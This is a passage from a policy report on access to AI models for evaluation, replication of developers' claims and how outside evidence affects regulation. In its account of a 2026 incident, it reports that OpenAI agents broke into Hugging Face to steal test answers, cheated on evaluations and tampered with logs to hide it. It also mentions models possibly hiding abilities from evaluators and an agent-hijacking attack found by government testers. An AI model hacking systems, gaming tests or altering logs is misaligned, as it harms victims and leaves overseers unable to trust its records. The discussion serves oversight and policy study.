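LMArena later changed some of its rules. Its policy had mentioned anonymous testing of unreleased models since March 2024, but LMArena (2025) updated it in September to state that any developer may test several versions. LMArena now marks scores from private tests as preliminary until enough new votes arrive, and keeps a public list of retired models. Arena (2026), as the company now calls itself, also requires developers to confirm in writing that the model they release is the one it tested.

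The September 2025 policy did not adopt the paper's main recommendation, to publish every score, including those of abandoned versions. Willison had criticized LMArena's first reply for ignoring it. An official who sees one high score still can't tell how many versions the developer tested to get it.

### Joint testing and unequal control

Government institutes also have unequal control over tests they carry out together. Adan and colleagues, who studied Kenya's part in a 2025 joint test, compared the roles of ten institutes in three international joint tests. In all three, the lead institutes also ran the models and built the analysis tools. Kenya annotated and analyzed Kiswahili answers in one test and designed new tasks in the next, but the lead institutes' tools still scored those tasks.

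In the second of these exercises, the automated scoring was least reliable for Telugu, Hindi and Swahili. The Kenyan researchers were well placed to notice mistakes in Swahili but had little control over the scoring. If the university group comparing refusals in English and Swahili used a similar scorer, the group might mistake a scoring error for a difference in safety.

Adan and colleagues argue that giving researchers access without control over priorities, methods and publication can keep them dependent. For example, an African research community designed Uhura, a benchmark in African languages, but used free credits from OpenAI, one of the developers whose models it tested. The team translated English benchmarks instead of starting from risks that African users face, and had no documented right to more credits when new models came out.

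More computing power would not always help. Hospitals in five African countries supplied fetal ultrasound scans for a study, but a team in Barcelona designed it and ran it on a single consumer-grade GPU. By contrast, Sunbird AI in Uganda controlled its own design, data and publication, and a foundation grant paid for the roughly 20 GPU-hours it used on powerful chips.

These cases make the argument plausible, but they don't prove that outside control caused the dependence. The documents can't show whether an institute was excluded or chose a smaller role. No record shows Canada, a rich country, running models in the joint tests either. Twelve African projects and three joint exercises are too few for firm statistical conclusions, and some institutes may have done unrecorded work.

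Adan and colleagues suggest that each participant get direct access to the models for several years, lead at least one part of the exercise, including its scoring, and be free to publish separately. These remedies would be sensible even if some institutes chose their roles.

### What outsiders can replicate

Developers have good reasons to produce much of the evidence themselves. They have the closest access to their models and employ many of the people best able to test them. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, a January 2025 paper, treats the need for skills and information as a central problem in choosing who should develop tests, alongside conflicts of interest. Sometimes the developer is the obvious choice. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, recommend that long-term capability testing take place outside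 developers. But they think developers are best placed to track how far AI is automating their own research, because outsiders would have to guess from indirect signs. (Models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic drafted most of that RAND report, under human direction.)

Developers also publish some unfavorable results. Anthropic, for example, has reported that people used Claude for recruitment fraud and malware development. Strauss and colleagues point out that such disclosures focus on malicious users and neglect harms from ordinary commercial use. A company can more comfortably report misuse by criminals than harm caused by its own product, such as keeping lonely people talking for too long.

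Having outsiders replicate a developer's results is a better safeguard than relying on the developer's candor, but developers often don't commit to it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave OpenAI's framework 25 percent for replication by third parties. OpenAI made no general commitment to have its results replicated. It promised to work with outside evaluators only if it judged that a release warranted deeper testing and suitable evaluators were available.

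How much outsiders can check depends on the claim:

| Developer's claim | Who could check it | What they would still take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| The released model scores 80 percent on a public benchmark | Anyone with an account and enough money | That the model did not train on the questions |
| The chatbot refuses 97 percent of dangerous requests | Researchers with permission, if they have the original prompts and scoring rules | That the developer has not changed the safeguards since its own test |
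| The model lacks a dangerous ability even without safeguards | Government institutes and invited evaluators | That they received a representative version and the model did not hide the ability |
| Few users request a certain kind of help | Teams admitted to the developer's usage data | That the classifier labeled the conversations correctly |
| Monitoring catches most misbehavior by internal agents | Embedded evaluators | That the records they received are complete |
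| The training data contained no virology papers | Perhaps an embedded evaluator allowed to search the data | That the search covered all the data |
| The system card includes every important test | Perhaps an embedded evaluator with broad access to internal records | That staff recorded every test |

Only invited or embedded evaluators can check some claims, including some of those that matter most to a government. The public has to trust the evaluator as well as the developer on these claims.

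Even a successful replication can be misleading. Anyone who carefully reran FrontierMath before June 2026 could have obtained the same scores as Epoch, because both would have used the same faulty problems. Replication also can't expose a bad result that the developer left out. A developer could make omissions easier to detect by registering its planned tests with a regulator before running them and later reporting what happened to each one.

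## Whether access speeds up governance

Access to models, computing power and data clearly saves researchers time, but even replicated evidence doesn't change policy until someone with authority acts on it. Whether access also helps governments act sooner depends on how much of the delay comes from the research and how much from politics.

### From a question to a decision

Suppose a legislator asks whether chatbots give more dangerous answers in Swahili than in English, and wants a rule if they do. Researchers have to get access to the chatbots, design and run a test, have other experts review the results, and publish them. Someone then has to persuade officials, who must pass a law or enforce an existing one.

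| Step | Effect of better access | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Obtain access | Much shorter | A standing agreement spares evaluators a new negotiation for each model |
| Design the test | Somewhat shorter | Researchers can start from the developer's own prompts and scoring rules |
| Run the test | Often shorter | Next-word probabilities reduce the samples needed, but internal records take time to read |
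| Review the results | Mixed | Reviewers can repeat the test only if they have access too |
| Publish | Unchanged or longer | The developer may want to check for confidential material |
| Persuade officials | Little direct effect | Officials also weigh costs, jobs and foreign competition |
| Legislate or enforce | None | This depends on votes, legal powers and staff |

Suppose it takes 30 days to get access, 40 to design and run the test, 30 to review and publish it, and 300 to persuade a legislature to pass a law, for a total of 400 days. If access became immediate and the test took half as long, the process would be 50 days shorter, or about 12 percent. A regulator that already had the power to act might need only 30 days instead of the legislature's 300. The original total would then be 130 days, and saving the same 50 days would shorten it by 38 percent.

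Faster access is more useful to the European Commission, which can already demand information and impose fines, than to a US senator who still has to get enough votes to pass a bill.

### The evidence dilemma

The International AI Safety Report, written by 96 experts under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act on thin evidence may adopt ineffective or unnecessary rules, but if they wait, they may be unprepared for a sudden improvement in AI abilities, and it may then be too late to prevent the harm.

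*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* quotes this passage and proposes that governments ease the dilemma by adopting policies that produce evidence, such as requiring developers to publish safety information, protecting outside researchers, and collecting reports of harm from AI systems already in use. The report also counts simulations and the history of other industries as evidence. It points out that people can predict a nuclear weapon would do great damage without watching one explode.

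The California Report on Frontier AI Policy came out as a draft on March 18, 2025 and in final form on June 17. The final version said that evidence of weapons risks and of models escaping human control had grown in those three months. Much of the new evidence it cited came from developers' own system cards, and was available only because the companies chose to publish it.

California's experience also shows that a demand for evidence can end in a law. In September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an AI safety bill, SB 1047, called for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science", and commissioned the report. A year later, he signed SB 53, the state's disclosure law. The report drew mainly on published research, so special access to models played little part in the outcome.

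### When a demand for evidence causes delay

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) warns that calls for more evidence can also be used to delay regulation indefinitely. Tobacco and fossil fuel companies used them this way for decades. The paper compares a doctor's 1965 testimony to Congress opposing action on tobacco with a 2024 letter from members of Congress opposing SB 1047, and the two are hard to tell apart. Similar wording doesn't prove a similar motive, since people can sincerely want better evidence before they restrict a useful technology. But Casper and colleagues also found that a prominent 2024 article calling for evidence-based AI policy did not disclose that five of its 17 authors had business ties to the industry.

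Delay is a particular risk when the company facing regulation controls access. The company can refuse a test and then object that nobody has demonstrated a danger. It may also avoid creating evidence. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice warning companies that an engineer's email about a design fault could help the other side in a lawsuit. A regulator that later gets the right to read the company's files may find little evidence in them.

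A good safety record can mislead officials too. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it broke apart during launch in 1986. Nine successes in a row are consistent with a failure rate as high as 28 percent, by the same calculation that gives 1 percent for 300 chatbot trials without a failure.

Casper and colleagues respond by separating two kinds of rule. Substantive regulation limits what developers can do with their systems, like a ban on a food ingredient. Process regulation governs how they go about it, like a requirement to print nutrition facts. Weak evidence may justify postponing substantive rules, but it is a reason to adopt process rules now, because they help people find out whether substantive rules are necessary. The paper lists 15 process goals, including model registration, incident reports, whistleblower protection and independent risk assessments.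 As of February 2025, none of the seven jurisdictions it compared fully required independent assessments, though China, the EU and South Korea partly required them.

A calculation shows why the distinction matters. Suppose AI has a 1 percent chance of causing $10 billion of damage next year, an expected loss of $100 million. A $5 billion ban that prevented all the damage would not be worth it. A $5 million reporting rule would be worth it even if it prevented only a tenth of the damage, because it would save an expected $10 million. If the reports then showed that the chance of damage was 60 percent, the expected loss would be $6 billion, and the ban would be worth it too.

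Process rules can be burdensome. Casper and colleagues call the harm from making a few extra companies register their systems practically negligible, which seems fair, but a yearly audit can cost $1 million or more and occupy evaluators needed for other work. Casper and colleagues also address the fear that reporting rules will lead to stricter ones. They argue that if this happens, it will be because the information persuaded policymakers, which is how a democracy should work.

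A legislature could also remove the incentive to refuse access. If a developer turned down a reasonable test, the law could bar it from citing the lack of a result in its own defense.

### The Hugging Face timeline

OpenAI's agents stopped attacking Hugging Face on July 13, 2026. The next 11 weeks are a useful test of how much outside evidence speeds up a government's response.

| Date in 2026 | Days after the attack | Event |
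|---|---|---|
| July 16 | 3 | Hugging Face disclosed the attack |
| July 21 | 8 | OpenAI said its models were responsible |
| July 23 | 10 | News reports described a House "kill switch" bill |
| August 26 | 44 | The outside investigators and OpenAI published their reports |
| September 10 | 59 | News of a Senate investigation of OpenAI |
| September 29 | 78 | Trump and six companies signed the voluntary White House accord |
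| September 30 | 79 | METR's president testified to a Senate subcommittee |

Lawmakers made two proposals about a month before METR published its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). A kill switch bill would let the government shut down or restrict risky models, according to *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). Six House members from both parties proposed independent audits within days of OpenAI's disclosure, according to a news report posted by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. The companies' own announcements prompted both proposals, and Hugging Face, as the victim, could make the first announcement without OpenAI's permission.

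The investigators' access did more to improve the evidence than to speed up the response. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had broken in to steal the answers to a test. Chris Painter, METR's president, later told senators that the break-in was "just an offshoot" of a larger effort to cheat on the tests. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that he also said the agents had spent days trying to hide the cheating, partly by interfering with logs. This matters to anyone drafting technical rules, because a developer could lock away every answer key and still have agents that tamper with the records its staff rely on.

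The senators disagreed mostly about matters that no investigation of OpenAI could settle. Josh Hawley, the Republican chairman, wanted developers to pay for the damage their systems cause. Gary Peters and Joni Ernst worried that China would not slow down if the United States did, while Ruben Gallego doubted that a government as controlling as China's would let AI agents operate unchecked. *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) reports that the hearing ended without agreement on next steps.

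No binding federal decision on frontier model safety appears to have followed by early December. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills. That same month, OpenAI itself asked Congress for mandatory testing, independent assessment and incident reporting (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*). California passed its two laws on evaluators in September, but neither requires developers to admit an evaluator. In mid-November, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (Crowell & Moring, 2026) still treated frontier safety rules as proposals with uncertain scope and timing.

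Congress can act when enough members agree. On December 3, Trump signed a bipartisan law on energy permits that, according to AP's *Trump signs bill to speed up permitting for energy projects*, requires new data centers to plan to pay for the electricity demand they add or build their own supply. Electricity costs are visible to voters in their monthly bills, unlike an AI agent's tampering with a log, which few voters will ever see.

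One incident in an election year is too little evidence to conclude that the outside report had no effect. News of the Senate investigation came 15 days after the report, and the next Congress may still use the findings. A court could also act before Congress does. On September 29, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI under California's computer-access law and asked for an order to keep the company's agents out of other people's systems. OpenAI says the suit has no merit.

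The longest delay in the episode may have come before the attack ended. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reports that the agents had been breaking into systems for two months without anyone realizing it. An evaluator already watching the developer's monitoring might have noticed sooner, but investigators who arrive after an incident can't recover that time. Evaluators also can't investigate incidents they never hear about. Representative Suhas Subramanyam, who supports the audit bill, said he couldn't be sure the attack was unprecedented because companies still report such incidents voluntarily.

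Arnold and Llerena, two experts quoted by Common Dreams, want a federal body that could investigate serious AI incidents and compel documents and testimony. They argue that no agency now has both the mandate and the expertise. Such a body might not finish much faster than METR did, but it wouldn't need OpenAI's consent, and OpenAI couldn't limit it to one week of events.

### Quick fixes by developers

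Outside findings lead to change fastest when the developer can act alone. In 2025, CAISI tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for the user. According to OpenAI, the government testers found two new security flaws that could let an attacker take control of the agent's session and impersonate the user on other websites. The attack worked about half the time. OpenAI says it fixed the flaws within one business day of hearing about them.

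No legislature could have protected users that quickly. But the fix changed only one product. Other developers did not have to look for the same weakness in their agents, and OpenAI did not have to invite CAISI back for the next version. A regulator would have to turn the finding into a general requirement for it to become governance, for example by making every developer test its agents for this type of attack and report the results. A quick private fix can make such a rule less likely, because officials no longer have an urgent problem to point to.

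### Evidence that goes out of date

Access can't shorten every study enough to keep up with new models. Officials often ask for randomized trials of whether AI helps novices do dangerous biology. Hong and colleagues (February 2026) ran one, assigning 153 people with little laboratory experience to work either with AI models or with the internet alone on tasks similar to those needed to build a virus from its genetic code. Four people in the AI group (5.2 percent) completed the core series of tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6 percent). With so few completions, the trial could not rule out a substantial effect in either direction. The AI group did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks.

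The trial ran from June to August 2025 with the models then available. By the month it was published, Anthropic alone had released Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. Better access would have saved little time, because the participants had to do weeks of laboratory work and the researchers then had to analyze the results.

How much such a delay matters depends on the trial's result. If the AI group had done much better, officials could reasonably have assumed that newer models would help at least as much, unless developers had added stronger safeguards. A finding of no clear benefit becomes outdated sooner, because the next model may help where the last one didn't. Officials can still use the trial as a baseline for later trials.

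The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, ran into the same problem with a much shorter test. Its staff tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok covertly, so they didn't need an invitation from the developers. Tom's Guide's *US senator readies AI safety hearings* (2026) reports that within 12 hours all four had produced information that could help someone plan a terrorist attack. OpenAI replied that the GAO had tested an older version of ChatGPT months earlier and that its newer models were safer. Senator Maggie Hassan, who had requested the study, called on Congress to legislate.

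OpenAI may be right about its newer models, but accepting this without another test would be unwise. The GAO could repeat its conversations with the current chatbots in days and publish the old and new results side by side. Congress could ask for updates every few months, which would be impractical with a laboratory trial.

Legislators can also settle the slow political debate over how to respond before the evidence arrives. A law might require a developer whose chatbot fails a standard test to fix the fault or restrict the feature within 30 days. A failed test would then lead straight to enforcement, without another debate about whether to act. Choosing the test and the passing score in advance is difficult, because developers will train their models to pass and a badly chosen test could miss the real danger. A regulator should therefore be able to change the test without a new law.

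### AI tools for policy research

Frontier models might also help governments by speeding up analysis. The Hugging Face investigators left much of their reading to AI agents. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) quotes them as saying that a manual analysis would have been "completely infeasible" in the time they had. The material included more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had exchanged. At one minute each, three people reading eight hours a day would have needed about 49 days for these alone, but the investigators had six days on site.

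The investigators' main tool, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, was one of the models that had taken part in the attack. Hjalmar Wijk, METR's chief scientist, called its analysis "very credulous" because the rogue agents' reasoning often swayed it. The investigators noticed no lies in its analysis but weren't confident they would have detected one.

This case shows that a model can make an investigation possible, but not how much time it saves, because nobody did the same work by hand. A better measurement comes from business consulting. Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2023) randomly gave some of 758 consultants access to GPT-4. On tasks that suited the model, consultants who used it worked about 25 percent faster than those without it. On a problem chosen to be beyond its abilities, they were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer. Today's models are far stronger, so neither figure should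 be applied to policy work now, but the experiment shows why models shouldn't be judged on speed alone.

A government could run a similar trial cheaply. It could randomly split analysts into two groups, have both compare the same audit bills, and give only one group a frontier model. It would record the total time each group took, including time spent checking the model's output. Reviewers who didn't know which group had written each analysis would then count the errors.

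Analysts who use these tools also face a conflict of interest, because the model may come from a company that the proposed law would regulate. Someone using OpenAI's model to compare audit bills should at least repeat the work with another company's model and check any important disagreement between the models against the text of the bills.
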